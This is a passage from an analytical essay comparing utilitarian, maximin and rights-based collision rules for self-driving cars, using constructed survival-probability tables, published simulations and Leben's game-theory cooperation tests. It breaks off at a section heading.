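The second version gives priority to people who did not create the danger. The software compares their survival probabilities first and uses everyone else's only to break a tie. The designer must therefore decide who created the danger. Woollard discusses the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's argument that people who use self-driving cars are responsible for bringing a risk onto the road, so their cars should shift that risk from outsiders to users. On this view, the pedestrians have priority, and the car swerves because that raises each pedestrian's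 survival probability from 0.05 to 0.99.

But the four pedestrians stumbled out from behind a parked car, so someone could reasonably argue that they created the danger. The passenger would then have priority, and the car would brake.

| Version | Who has priority | Choice | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane is the default | Passenger, who is safe if the car brakes | Brake | 1.19 |
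| Priority to those who did not create the danger, with car users responsible | Pedestrians | Swerve | 3.97 |
| Priority to those who did not create the danger, with pedestrians responsible | Passenger | Brake | 1.19 |

The two versions therefore disagree if car users are responsible and agree if the pedestrians are. When the car swerves under Kauppinen's view, it saves the larger group, but not because that group is larger. With four passengers, one pedestrian and the same survival probabilities, it would still swerve, leaving 1.03 expected survivors, compared with 4.01 if it braked.

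Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but thinks its role is more complicated than Kauppinen suggests. For instance, responsibility may matter partly because it helps determine whether the user counts as doing harm when the car hits someone. Responsibility is also difficult to judge in practice, because a passenger in a driverless taxi didn't design the car or choose its speed, and may have less control over the danger than a pedestrian who decides when to cross.

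### People who are not part of the traffic

Hübner and White propose a mixed rule that keeps more of the utilitarian approach. The car would minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but it could not involve anyone else to reduce the total harm. They offer two ways to distinguish involved from uninvolved people and don't choose between them.

One rights-based approach considers what would happen if the car took no action. People who would then be unharmed are uninvolved, and have a negative right not to be killed by the car. People who would be harmed are involved, and have only a positive right to be helped. Another approach considers where people are and whether they chose to be in traffic. Someone in a café or on the pavement can reasonably expect to be safe, and may get no benefit from self-driving cars. Someone who has chosen to enter traffic should know its dangers, and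 so has a weaker claim to protection.

These definitions give different answers in the base case. Under the first, if braking counts as taking no action, the passenger would be unharmed and is therefore uninvolved, so the car must not swerve. Under the second, the passenger and the pedestrians have all entered traffic, so the car minimises harm and swerves. The motorcyclist beside the interstate jaywalkers is also classified differently, as uninvolved under the first definition, because the motorcyclist would be safe if the car stayed in its lane, but as involved under the second, because the motorcyclist is taking part in traffic.

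Whichever definition a designer chose, Hübner and White think fixed limits would make cars more predictable. Other drivers could learn that a self-driving car never mounts the pavement, but they could hardly predict the result of a complicated calculation of harms. This is an advantage, and the car can identify a pavement more easily than it can judge blame. But an absolute ban would be hard to defend when the risk to a bystander is slight. It might require a car to hit a full bus to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone on the pavement. Designers who allowed an exception for slight risks would again have to set a threshold.

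Tobey Scharding's *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2020) also rejects deciding by numbers alone, but for a different reason. Scharding argues that killing the smaller group only because it is smaller disrespects its members' humanity. Even so, the algorithm Scharding defends would probably kill fewer people.

A weighted lottery would be one way to achieve this. If each of the five people in the base case had one ticket, the car would have a four-in-five chance of swerving. The passenger's overall chance of survival would be about 0.21, and each pedestrian's would be about 0.80. This gives the passenger a chance that the utilitarian rule doesn't, but on average about 0.56 fewer people would survive than if the car always swerved. The lottery would also give a person in a café the same ticket as everyone else, so it wouldn't provide the special protection that Hübner and White want for bystanders.

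### Necessity and harms that cost nobody anything

Filippo Santoni de Sio's *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017) looks for guidance in the English and American doctrine of necessity, which can justify an otherwise criminal act committed to prevent something worse. Keeling (2018), in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, reports that Santoni de Sio rejects programs that would systematically hit people who were not otherwise involved in the accident. Keeling objects that this answer relies on a right to life that utilitarians don't accept as a separate moral consideration. It therefore can't settle a disagreement between them and rights theorists.

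Keeling looks for a narrower principle that both could accept, starting from two English cases. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two starving castaways killed and ate a cabin boy, and the court rejected their defence of necessity. In the later case *Re A*, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation would certainly kill the weaker twin and give the other a 90 per cent chance of survival, while both would almost certainly die without it. The castaways had to choose whose life to sacrifice, since they could have killed any one of their group to save the rest, but the surgeons faced no such choice because the weaker twin would die either way.

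Keeling derives a principle from this difference, based on Pareto efficiency. An option is Pareto efficient if no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Under this principle, if exactly one option is Pareto efficient, a car is justified in taking it, other things being equal. Suppose a self-driving car meets a speeding human driver head-on at a blind bend. If it brakes, its passenger and the other driver will probably both die. If it leaves the road, its passenger will probably die but the other driver will live. Keeling's principle permits it to leave the road.

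Utilitarians can accept leaving the road because it saves an extra life. Keeling argues that many rights theorists can accept it too, since the passenger would have died anyway. Leaving the road adds no risk for the passenger, so it passes the filter described earlier at any threshold. A car that only braked in every dilemma would let both people die.

Keeling presents the principle as only a partial answer. In the base case, braking is better for the passenger and swerving is better for the pedestrians, so both options are Pareto efficient and the principle doesn't determine which one the car should take. Small differences can also prevent it from applying. If the passenger in the head-on crash had a 0.02 chance of survival if the car braked and 0.01 if it left the road, both options would be efficient, even if leaving the road raised the other driver's chance from 0.02 to 0.99.

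## Where the three rules choose differently

Suppose a car can only brake in its lane or swerve, and a rights-based rule keeps it in its lane. The utilitarian rule alone, the maximin rule alone, or both may instead require it to swerve. The payoff tables below are constructed examples of these three cases. They use the filter as the rights-based rule, with braking in lane as the default. In every table, swerving adds a risk of at least 0.10 to someone who has not consented, so any threshold below 0.10 keeps the car in its lane.

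### Only the utilitarian rule swerves

An empty driverless car is heading towards ten pedestrians, and there is a cyclist in the next lane.

| Manoeuvre | Each of ten pedestrians | Cyclist | Sum | Lowest | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| Swerve | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the car swerves because swerving gives the higher sum. Under the maximin rule, it stays because the lowest value is 0.20 if it stays and 0.10 if it swerves, although staying causes about nine times as many expected deaths.

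In general, suppose m people each have a survival probability of p if the car stays, one other person has q if it swerves, and everyone is otherwise safe. The utilitarian rule swerves if 1 − q is less than m(1 − p), and the maximin rule stays if p is higher than q. Both conditions hold when:

q < p < 1 − (1 − q)/m

With ten pedestrians and q at 0.10, the utilitarian and maximin rules disagree whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.91. With two pedestrians, the range is 0.10 to 0.55. Larger groups therefore produce more disagreement, and they also increase the extra expected deaths from following the maximin rule. When p is just above q, the maximin rule causes almost m times as many expected deaths as the utilitarian rule. The base case, with four pedestrians at 0.05 and a passenger at 0.01, has the same pattern.

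### Only the maximin rule swerves

A driverless minibus with nine passengers is heading towards a pedestrian. If it brakes, it hits the pedestrian squarely and the passengers are unharmed. If it swerves, it clips the pedestrian and goes down an embankment.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Each of nine passengers | Sum | Lowest | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.05 | 1.00 | 9.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
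| Swerve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The maximin rule requires the car to swerve, which raises the pedestrian's chance of survival from 5 to 90 per cent but increases total expected deaths by 0.05. Many people would probably accept that trade. The utilitarian rule forbids it, but only by that small margin. With one passenger fewer, swerving would cause 0.90 expected deaths, and both rules would require it.

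The maximin rule is less attractive with other figures. If staying gives one person a survival probability of p, and swerving gives all n people r, only the maximin rule swerves when:

p < r < 1 − (1 − p)/n

Here r can range from 0.05 to 0.905, so the table's value of 0.90 is almost the most favourable to maximin. If swerving left everyone with a 0.50 risk of death, it would cause five expected deaths instead of 0.95, and maximin would still require swerving.

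### Both rules swerve towards the safer rider

An empty car can brake in its lane and hit a motorcyclist without a helmet, or swerve and hit one wearing a helmet.

| Manoeuvre | Rider without helmet | Rider with helmet | Sum | Lowest | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swerve | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The utilitarian and maximin rules always agree when each path endangers one person, because the sum and the minimum then depend on the same number. Under both rules, the car swerves if the person in the other lane is more likely to survive than the person in its current lane. Under the rights-based rule, the car stays in its lane if swerving would impose a risk above the rule's threshold on the person in the other lane.

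Goodall and others had already noticed that a car minimising harm would hit the rider with the helmet. Jesse Kirkpatrick developed the objection in a 2016 article in *Slate* and Zócalo Public Square, arguing that it is unfair to penalise riders for wearing helmets, particularly where the law requires them. The rule might also discourage helmet use, which reduces deaths by 22 to 42 per cent according to the federal figures Kirkpatrick cites. (The table assumes 40 per cent.) Leben adds that the same objection applies to cars, since a collision algorithm would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating.

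Leben dismisses the worry about incentives as "silly". Dilemmas are so rare that giving up a helmet to avoid them would be like giving up a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people. The figures in the table would support this reply even if dilemmas were common. Suppose the other rider in a dilemma wears a helmet, and the car breaks ties at random. A rider who also wears one has an even chance of being hit, and so a 0.15 risk of death. A rider without one is safe, because the car hits the other person. Leaving the helmet at home lowers the risk of death by 0.15 in each such dilemma but raises it by 0.20 in every ordinary crash of the same severity. It would reduce the overall risk only for someone who met more than four dilemmas for every three ordinary crashes. Some riders might still misjudge the odds, but they have no good reason under this rule to ride without a helmet.

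Leben takes the charge of unfairness more seriously and makes two replies. First, "punish" and "target" are the wrong words, because punishment requires an intention to punish. If a car's brakes fail and it happens to run over a terrorist, nobody has punished the terrorist. Similarly, the algorithm is designed only to make the lowest survival probability as high as possible. Second, if people in the original position would choose leximin, its results are fair by definition.

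The point about intention is correct, but riders with helmets would still bear extra risk because they took a precaution. Unlike a brake failure, this pattern is one that programmers can foresee and change. The appeal to the original position depends on whether people there would choose leximin with helmets included in the estimates. They might prefer a version that ignored precautions.

Such a version would be easy to build. Leben already allows default values for age and size when the car can't detect them, and a designer could likewise give every motorcyclist the same survival probability. The car would then treat the two riders as tied and choose at random, which causes 0.40 expected deaths on average instead of 0.30. The rights-based rule also averages 0.40 if each rider is equally likely to be in the car's lane. It doesn't protect people who wear helmets either, because if the two riders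 changed places, it would hit the one with the helmet, as would the other two rules.

### Simulations with a utilitarian rule and a rule that holds the lane

Constructed tables show that the rules can disagree, but not how often they would or how much the disagreement would matter. Several research groups have run competing rules on the same simulated situations, though most left out maximin.

Pickering and Burnham compared two algorithms for a car that must either hit a barrier or steer into pedestrians. The algorithm they named after Kant always stays on course and hits the barrier, while the one they named after Bentham takes the path with the lower total harm score. They ran 45 cases, covering every combination of three starting speeds, zero to two people in the car, and zero to four pedestrians. Each person's harm score depends on the severity of their injury, with five levels scored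 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400.

| People in the car | Total cost, "Bentham" | Total cost, "Kant" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1,096 | 1,406 |
| Two | 1,531 | 2,150 |

The study scores the Bentham algorithm on the quantity it minimises, so no other algorithm could have scored better. About three-quarters of its reported advantage comes from the six cases with people in the car and nobody in the other lane. In those cases it steers around the barrier into the empty lane, so there is no dilemma.

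The study's main example also appears to contain an arithmetic error. Pickering and Burnham give a harm score of 390 for hitting the barrier with two occupants and 476 for hitting two pedestrians, so both algorithms choose the barrier. But the predicted damage to the car is 71 per cent of the way from the level weighted 36 to the level weighted 576, which gives about 417 for each occupant, or 834 in total. Swapping the two weights produces the published figure. With the corrected score, the Bentham algorithm would steer into the pedestrians.

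Pickering and Burnham did not test maximin, but its choice can be inferred from their model. At the two higher speeds, with the correction, the cost per person is lower for a pedestrian than for an occupant. As with the minibus, maximin would therefore be the only rule to change course, steering the car into the pedestrians even if there were four of them. The Bentham algorithm would hit the barrier.

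In a newer study, *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained software to make the choice. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision and the car must hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. Their utilitarian answer is the option that hits the fewest pedestrians, and their "Kantian" answer is always to hold course. The two answers differ in 140 scenarios, or 70 per cent, but that rate reflects how the researchers built the scenarios and is little guide to how often the answers would differ in real traffic.

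Mbrice and colleagues then tried to teach the software to give utilitarian answers through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward. When the reward depended partly on two college students' judgements of which actions were more ethical, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. Without those judgements, it did so in 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the students preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the software learned this preference.

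Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer. They attribute the result to a moral preference for inaction or self-sacrifice. But the software trained on the students' judgements sometimes swerved right and never left, although left was the utilitarian answer in half the scenarios. Such a preference would not obviously distinguish left from right, so at least part of the result may be a training failure.

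### Simulations that include Rawls or cover ordinary driving

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) compares a rule based on Rawls with a utilitarian rule and an egalitarian one, which gives extra weight to uneven harms. In the simulation, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid two pedestrians, and the researchers then place an oncoming vehicle directly in front of it. The car can hit the vehicle, a pedestrian or a roadside barrier. The harm to each road user depends on how much the collision changes that person's speed.

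The car hit a pedestrian under all three rules. Its speed at impact was 3.1 metres per second (about 11 km/h) under the utilitarian rule, 4 (about 14 km/h) under the Rawlsian rule and 4.5 (about 16 km/h) under the egalitarian rule. The utilitarian rule produced the mildest collision, but this was a single scene and a poor test of the difference between minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off person. In the researchers' published lists of possible actions and expected harms for each rule, the action with the lowest total harm always has the lowest maximum harm too, so plain utilitarian and plain maximin rules would have made the same choice. The model also leaves out the number of people in each vehicle, which is one of the main reasons the two rules would choose differently.

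The Rawlsian rule used by de Moura and colleagues also differs from plain maximin. It starts with the action that spreads harm most evenly, then reduces the greatest harm only if nobody else's harm increases. Suppose one path harms two people by 5 and 6, and another harms them by 5.5 and 2. Maximin selects the second path because its greatest harm is 5.5 rather than 6. The Rawlsian rule keeps the first because switching would raise one person's harm from 5 to 5.5.

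*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* compares three planners in 683 simulated scenarios of ordinary driving at junctions, at merges and on a highway. One minimises risk to the car itself, another minimises risk to other road users, and a "collective" planner minimises the sum of both. The collective planner is the closest to a utilitarian rule, although it also takes account of travel efficiency. Compared with the planner that minimises only the car's own risk, it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent and raised the car's risk by between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent. The planner that minimises only other road users' risk produced the highest total risk, because it exposed its own car to so much.

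This result supports counting everyone's risk, but it doesn't show whether adding up the risks is better than maximin. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) ran 2,000 scenarios with a planner that combines maximin with other principles, but they didn't run maximin and the utilitarian rule separately.

The rules might disagree less with better information about the car's options. In *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2022) combined crash data with ethical theories in three scenarios and concluded that understanding the available choices and their consequences more fully can reduce disagreement between theories. For example, suppose the car facing ten pedestrians and a cyclist could also brake while steering between them, giving each of the 11 people a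 survival probability of 0.95. This option would cause 0.55 expected deaths, fewer than either original option, and would have the highest minimum survival probability, so the utilitarian and maximin rules would both choose it. The rights-based rule would too, if its threshold allowed a 0.05 risk to the cyclist and its final step favoured saving more people.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no ethical framework is best on every criterion. It also calls Rawlsian approaches computationally intractable, because current sensors and software can't judge in real time who is most vulnerable. This is a serious difficulty for maximin, but it also affects the utilitarian rule, which needs the same survival probabilities. Once a computer has those probabilities, finding the lowest is about as easy as adding them up.

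### Leben's prediction about fatal collisions

Leben predicts that utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions in total than maximin cars, but that maximin cars might have fewer fatal ones. No published simulation appears to have tested this prediction. Leben's proposed test would vary the speeds and the number of objects on the road.

Maximin may lead to more collisions than the utilitarian rule, because it allows any number of mild harms to prevent a more serious one. Suppose a car can either hit a cyclist, who would have a 0.05 risk of death, or scrape four cars in turn, with a 0.02 risk to each driver. Under the utilitarian rule it hits the cyclist, because the total risk is 0.05 rather than 0.08. Under maximin it scrapes the four cars, because no one then faces a risk above 0.02. But neither rule is based on the number of collisions, and the result can be reversed. If the choice were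 between hitting two cyclists separately, with a 0.03 risk to each, and hitting one car carrying four people, with a 0.02 risk to each, the utilitarian rule would lead to two collisions and maximin to one.

Maximin can reduce the number of fatal collisions only when a single collision puts several people at risk, as in the minibus example. If each person's survival is independent of the others', the chance that somebody dies is 95 per cent if the minibus brakes and 65 per cent (1 − 0.90¹⁰) if it swerves. Maximin chooses the swerve, which makes a fatal crash less likely though it slightly increases the expected number of deaths. In the example of the ten pedestrians and the cyclist, maximin makes a fatal crash more likely. On the same assumption, a death is almost certain if the car stays in its lane, as maximin requires, and 90 per cent likely if it swerves.

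Which effect is larger depends on how often each kind of dilemma arises, and nobody has good data on that.

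## Testing each rule in games of cooperation

Leben thinks moral rules exist to get self-interested people to cooperate, so he judges each rule by how well it does this. He applies the rules to simple games in which self-interested players end up worse off than they need to be. He concludes that maximin always leads to cooperation, while the utilitarian and rights-based rules sometimes don't. If he is right, even someone who rejects the original position has a reason to prefer maximin.

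### The games

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each person's result depends partly on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Sometimes the equilibrium is also the best outcome for everyone. In one of Leben's examples, two friends would most like to go skydiving together. The equilibrium is for both to jump, and they need no moral rule to reach it.

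The philosopher David Hume described a harder case, in which two farmers' corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so they work alone and both lose their crops. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. In Leben's version, two players, Ethan and Sean, can each cooperate or defect. The best outcome for each player, worth 3, is to exploit the other by defecting while the other cooperates. Each gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if he is the one exploited.

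Ethan does better by defecting, whatever Sean does. He gets 3 rather than 2 if Sean cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if Sean defects. The same is true for Sean, so both defect and get 1 each. If both cooperated instead, they would get 2 each. This would be a universal Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes every player better off.

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Sharing a stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and hunting a stag alone is worth 0. Neither gains by exploiting the other, but hunting the stag is risky. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. In a third equilibrium, each hunter tosses a coin to decide, and they hunt the stag together only a quarter of the time.

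Leben adds a variant that he calls the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Sean gets 1,000 for exploiting Ethan. The table gives Ethan's payoff first and Sean's second:

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Ethan cooperates | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1000 |
| Only Sean cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
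| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A rule passes Leben's test if it picks an outcome that makes every player better off than the self-interested equilibrium, whenever such an outcome exists. A rule that fails has picked a non-cooperative outcome. In the Stag Hunt, the self-interested equilibrium is the one in which both players hunt hares. In all three games, a rule must pick mutual cooperation to pass.

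### How the three rules perform

The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, the totals are 4, 1 and 2. The rule passes both games because it picks mutual cooperation. But in the repugnant version, it picks the outcome worth 0 to Ethan and 1,000 to Sean. It fails because Ethan would have got 1 if both had followed their own interests. Leben adds that similar reasoning might justify a form of slavery if it made the masters' lives good enough.

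Any payoff for exploitation above 4 gives the same result as 1,000. But if the payoffs were money, Sean could give Ethan 500 and both would be far better off than if they had cooperated. The failure is therefore more serious when the players can't share their gains, such as when the payoffs are chances of survival.

No one can have a survival probability of 1,000, but the same problem can arise when one vehicle carries many people. Suppose a car with one person in it meets a minibus carrying nine on a narrow road. Each vehicle can pull onto the verge or stay on the road:

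| Outcome | Person in car | Each of nine in minibus | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pull over | 0.97 | 0.97 | 9.70 | 0.97 |
| Only the car pulls over | 0.85 | 0.99 | 9.76 | 0.85 |
| Only the minibus pulls over | 0.99 | 0.85 | 8.64 | 0.85 |
| Neither pulls over | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.90 |

Each vehicle's occupants are safer if it stays on the road, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium neither pulls over. Under the utilitarian rule, only the car pulls over. This lowers its occupant's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.85, so the rule fails the test. But this choice causes 0.24 expected deaths, compared with 0.30 if both pull over, and many people would not find it repugnant.

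Leben argues that a rights-based rule passes both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who exploits the other gains by causing the other's loss, which violates the other's rights. If neither may exploit the other, both cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare gets a payoff of 1 whatever the other does, so the gain doesn't come at the other's expense. The rule permits the hunters to cooperate but gives them no reason to, so it fails.

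The first of these results depends on whether defecting violates someone's rights. Theft does, but Hume's farmer only refuses to help, and natural rights theorists deny that anyone has a duty to help. His refusal would violate a right only if he had promised to help. The payoffs are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the rule passes.

The result for the Stag Hunt depends on using a pure rights theory. The filter described earlier, which removes options that make anyone worse off than a default, can do better. If the default is mutual defection and no losses are allowed, the filter removes the two outcomes in which only one hunter goes after the stag. The utilitarian rule or leximin then picks mutual cooperation from those that remain.

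Maximin passes all three games. In each game, the lowest payoff is 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if neither does and 0 if only one does, so the amount Sean could gain by exploiting Ethan doesn't matter. Maximin also requires both the car and the minibus to pull over.

### A game in which maximin fails

Leben claims that leximin produces cooperation in any cooperation game. The following game, which is not from his book, shows that this is false:

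| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Each player ranks the four outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first player gets 3 rather than 2 by defecting if the second cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the second defects. The second player likewise gets 12 rather than 11, or 10 rather than 3. Both therefore defect and get 1 and 10, although mutual cooperation would give them 2 and 11.

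The utilitarian rule picks mutual cooperation and passes. Maximin picks the outcome in which each player gets 3, because the lowest payoff there is higher than in any other outcome. Leximin picks the same outcome, since there is no tie to break. The second player then gets 7 less than in the equilibrium. Maximin in effect requires one player to cooperate while the other defects, and Leben objects to the utilitarian rule when it does this.

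Some people may reasonably prefer this outcome because it is equal and gives the poorer player the most, but this appeals to fairness, not cooperation. A self-interested second player would have no reason to accept the rule, since they could get 10 by ignoring it.

Leben's proof about leximin is consistent with this result, because it shows only that leximin never picks an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. The outcome (3, 3) meets that condition, since every alternative gives the first player less. But an outcome can meet it and still leave someone worse off than in the equilibrium. The utilitarian rule's choices also meet the condition, because making someone better off without making anyone else worse off always raises the total, so the proof gives no reason to prefer leximin to the utilitarian rule.

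Leben's three games could not have shown the problem, because both players get 1 in the equilibrium he wants to improve on. When all players get the same payoff in equilibrium, any outcome that is better for everyone has a higher minimum payoff. Maximin picks an outcome with a minimum at least that high, so everyone gains. It can fail only when some players get more than others in the equilibrium.

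That is common on the road. Suppose a motorcyclist and a car passenger have survival probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 in equilibrium, and 0.60 and 0.97 if the rider and the car both cooperate. If a third outcome gives them 0.70 and 0.75, maximin picks it, even though the passenger's chance is 0.20 lower than in equilibrium.

### Measuring gains from the equilibrium

Maximin passes if it compares each player's gain or loss relative to the equilibrium. In the game above, mutual cooperation changes the payoffs by +1 and +1. The changes are −1 and +2 if only the first player cooperates, and +2 and −7 if only the second does. Mutual defection is the equilibrium, so its changes are 0 and 0. The lowest changes in these four outcomes are 1, −1, −7 and 0, respectively, so maximin picks mutual cooperation.

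This works in every cooperation game. If some outcome makes everyone better off than the equilibrium, its smallest gain is above zero. The outcome that maximin picks has a smallest gain at least as large, so everyone gains there too. This change does not help the utilitarian rule, because it subtracts the same total from every outcome and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Leben already recommends measuring changes, but from the situation before anyone acts. This fixes the counterexample if the players start with 1 and 10, but not if both start with nothing, because the changes then equal the original payoffs. It also makes little difference in most crashes.

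Measuring from the equilibrium also has a drawback, because it protects whatever advantages people have there. Leben describes an "Exploitation Game" with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that one player can force the other to cooperate, as a master forces a slave. If the master defects, the master gets 3 and the slave gets 0. If the master cooperates, both get 2. A self-interested master defects. Ordinary maximin requires the master to cooperate, but maximin measured from the equilibrium leaves the slave exploited, because the master would lose 1 by cooperating.

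By Leben's formal definition, this is not a cooperation problem, since no available outcome is better for both players. He still maintains that it is one, because the payoffs are the same, and that the master acts wrongly. The master's act would also be wrong under maximin if changes were measured from (1, 1), the result if both players were free to choose. But using that starting point means assuming that advantages gained by force don't count, which is a moral judgement that can't come from the test.

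### Whether morality exists to produce cooperation

The test matters only if producing cooperation is what a moral rule should do. Leben supports this assumption with a method from biology. In the 1970s, John Krebs and colleagues worked out the most efficient way for a bird to find food, then found that great tits behaved much as their equations predicted. This suggested that the birds' behaviour had evolved to make foraging efficient. Leben looks for a similar match between moral judgements and successful strategies in repeated games.

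The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another many times. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. Many later strategies built on it, including 73 of the 223 in a 2004 competition. Leben argues that Tit-for-Tat closely matches two common moral rules, that it is wrong to harm people who have harmed no one and that it is permissible to harm those who have. He thinks such a close match would be very unlikely unless moral judgements had developed to support cooperation.

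Leben admits that this argument is not conclusive, since almost any two systems look alike when described in general enough terms. He also discusses simulations by Peter Danielson in which programs playing these games formed tribes of cooperators and defectors that went to war. If evolution produced our moral judgements in a similar way, it may have favoured loyalty to one's own group as much as cooperation with everyone. Leben regards the tribes as a flawed solution that was merely good enough to survive. That seems right, but it means we need some standard besides evolution to decide which of its results to keep.

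Murray's *Morals and Consent*, like Leben, traces morality to evolved cooperation between self-interested people. Its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Murray dismisses the "unit of selection" objection too quickly. The objection is that a trait can help genes spread without helping the people who carry them. This applies to Leben too, because his test measures what each player gains, and evolution may not have shaped moral judgements to serve individual players.

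Even if morality did evolve to produce cooperation, it doesn't follow that we should judge moral rules by that standard today. Leben answers by comparing morality to medicine. Antibiotics are objectively better than a potato for treating an infection, but only because the patient wants to recover. Similarly, he thinks some moral rules are objectively better for people who share the goal of cooperating.

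In *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, a podcast interview, the physicist Sean Carroll replies that our moral goals depend heavily on historical accident and that people could have different ones. Leben agrees that nothing is better or worse apart from shared goals, and Carroll thinks people agree on enough to build sensible moral systems. Still, this makes the test conditional on shared goals. Someone whose main goal is to prevent deaths could accept all of Leben's results and still prefer the utilitarian rule when the minibus meets the car. In his introduction, Leben suggests that such readers think of the book as "cooperation for robots".

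### Whether payoffs can be compared

Finding an equilibrium or an outcome that is better for everyone only requires comparing each player's payoffs with that same player's other payoffs. It matters that Sean prefers 3 to 2, but not whether his 2 is worth as much as Ethan's. The utilitarian and maximin rules require comparisons between players, because the utilitarian rule adds the two players' payoffs and the maximin rule depends on which of them is lower.

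This creates a problem for Leben's results. The numbers in his first two games only rank the outcomes, so a 3 means "best" and not "three times as good as 1". Replacing Sean's 3 with 1,000 leaves his ranking unchanged. If the numbers are only ranks, the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma is the same game as the original, and the utilitarian rule can't pass one and fail the other. The rule's failure therefore depends on treating the numbers as amounts. Leben acknowledges in a note that he switches from ranks to amounts and that some readers may object.

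The counterexample to maximin also depends on comparing the amounts the two players receive. If we subtracted 9 from each of the second player's payoffs, that player would still rank the outcomes in the same order and make the same choices, but (3, 3) would become (3, −6), and maximin would pick mutual cooperation. The counterexample works only if the second player really is much better off in the equilibrium.

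Leben compares primary goods such as health because happiness is hard to compare between people. He finds it obvious that a family gets more happiness from $200 of medicine that saves a child's life than a rich person gets from $200 shoes, but admits he could not prove this to a rich person who disagreed. Survival probabilities are easier to compare because they are measured on the same scale for everyone. The difficulty of comparing outcomes between people is therefore a more serious objection for the abstract games than for crashes, although we would still need a way to compare a death with a severe injury.

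### Whether a crash is a cooperation game

A game needs at least two players who make choices. The car and the minibus on the narrow road are in a game because each can pull over or stay on the road. In the base case, only the car chooses, because the pedestrians and the passenger can no longer affect the result, so there is no equilibrium for a rule to improve on. Keeling describes the problem as how to allocate risks of harm between different people, which fits the base case better than a game does. Buyers choosing between cars with different crash rules may be playing a game, but that is a separate decision.

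The base case also has no outcome that is better for everyone, so no rule can pass or fail Leben's test here. Leben calls such dilemmas "noncooperative" and notes that Tit-for-Tat can't resolve them, because cooperating with one person means defecting against another. He therefore wants a more general rule that produces cooperation where it is possible and also gives an answer where it isn't.

Many rules pass every cooperation game but lead to different actions in the base case. Suppose a car chooses an outcome that makes everyone better off than the equilibrium whenever one exists, and otherwise maximises expected survivors. It passes every cooperation game by definition, and it swerves in the base case. If it used maximin instead of maximising expected survivors, it would still pass every game, but it would brake in the base case. We therefore can't use these games to choose which of the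 two rules to install.

Leben could object that these rules join two unrelated principles, while leximin covers both kinds of case with one. Simplicity counts in leximin's favour, but plain leximin fails the counterexample. The version that measures changes from the equilibrium avoids this failure, but applying it to the base case requires choosing a different starting point.

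## How buyers, pedestrians and manufacturers respond to each rule

A payoff table describes a single crash, but a crash rule also affects what people do beforehand. Buyers may refuse a car that could sacrifice them, pedestrians may step in front of a car that always yields, and manufacturers may compete to protect their own customers. A rule that saves lives in every dilemma could therefore increase the total number of deaths.

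### What people approve of and what they would buy

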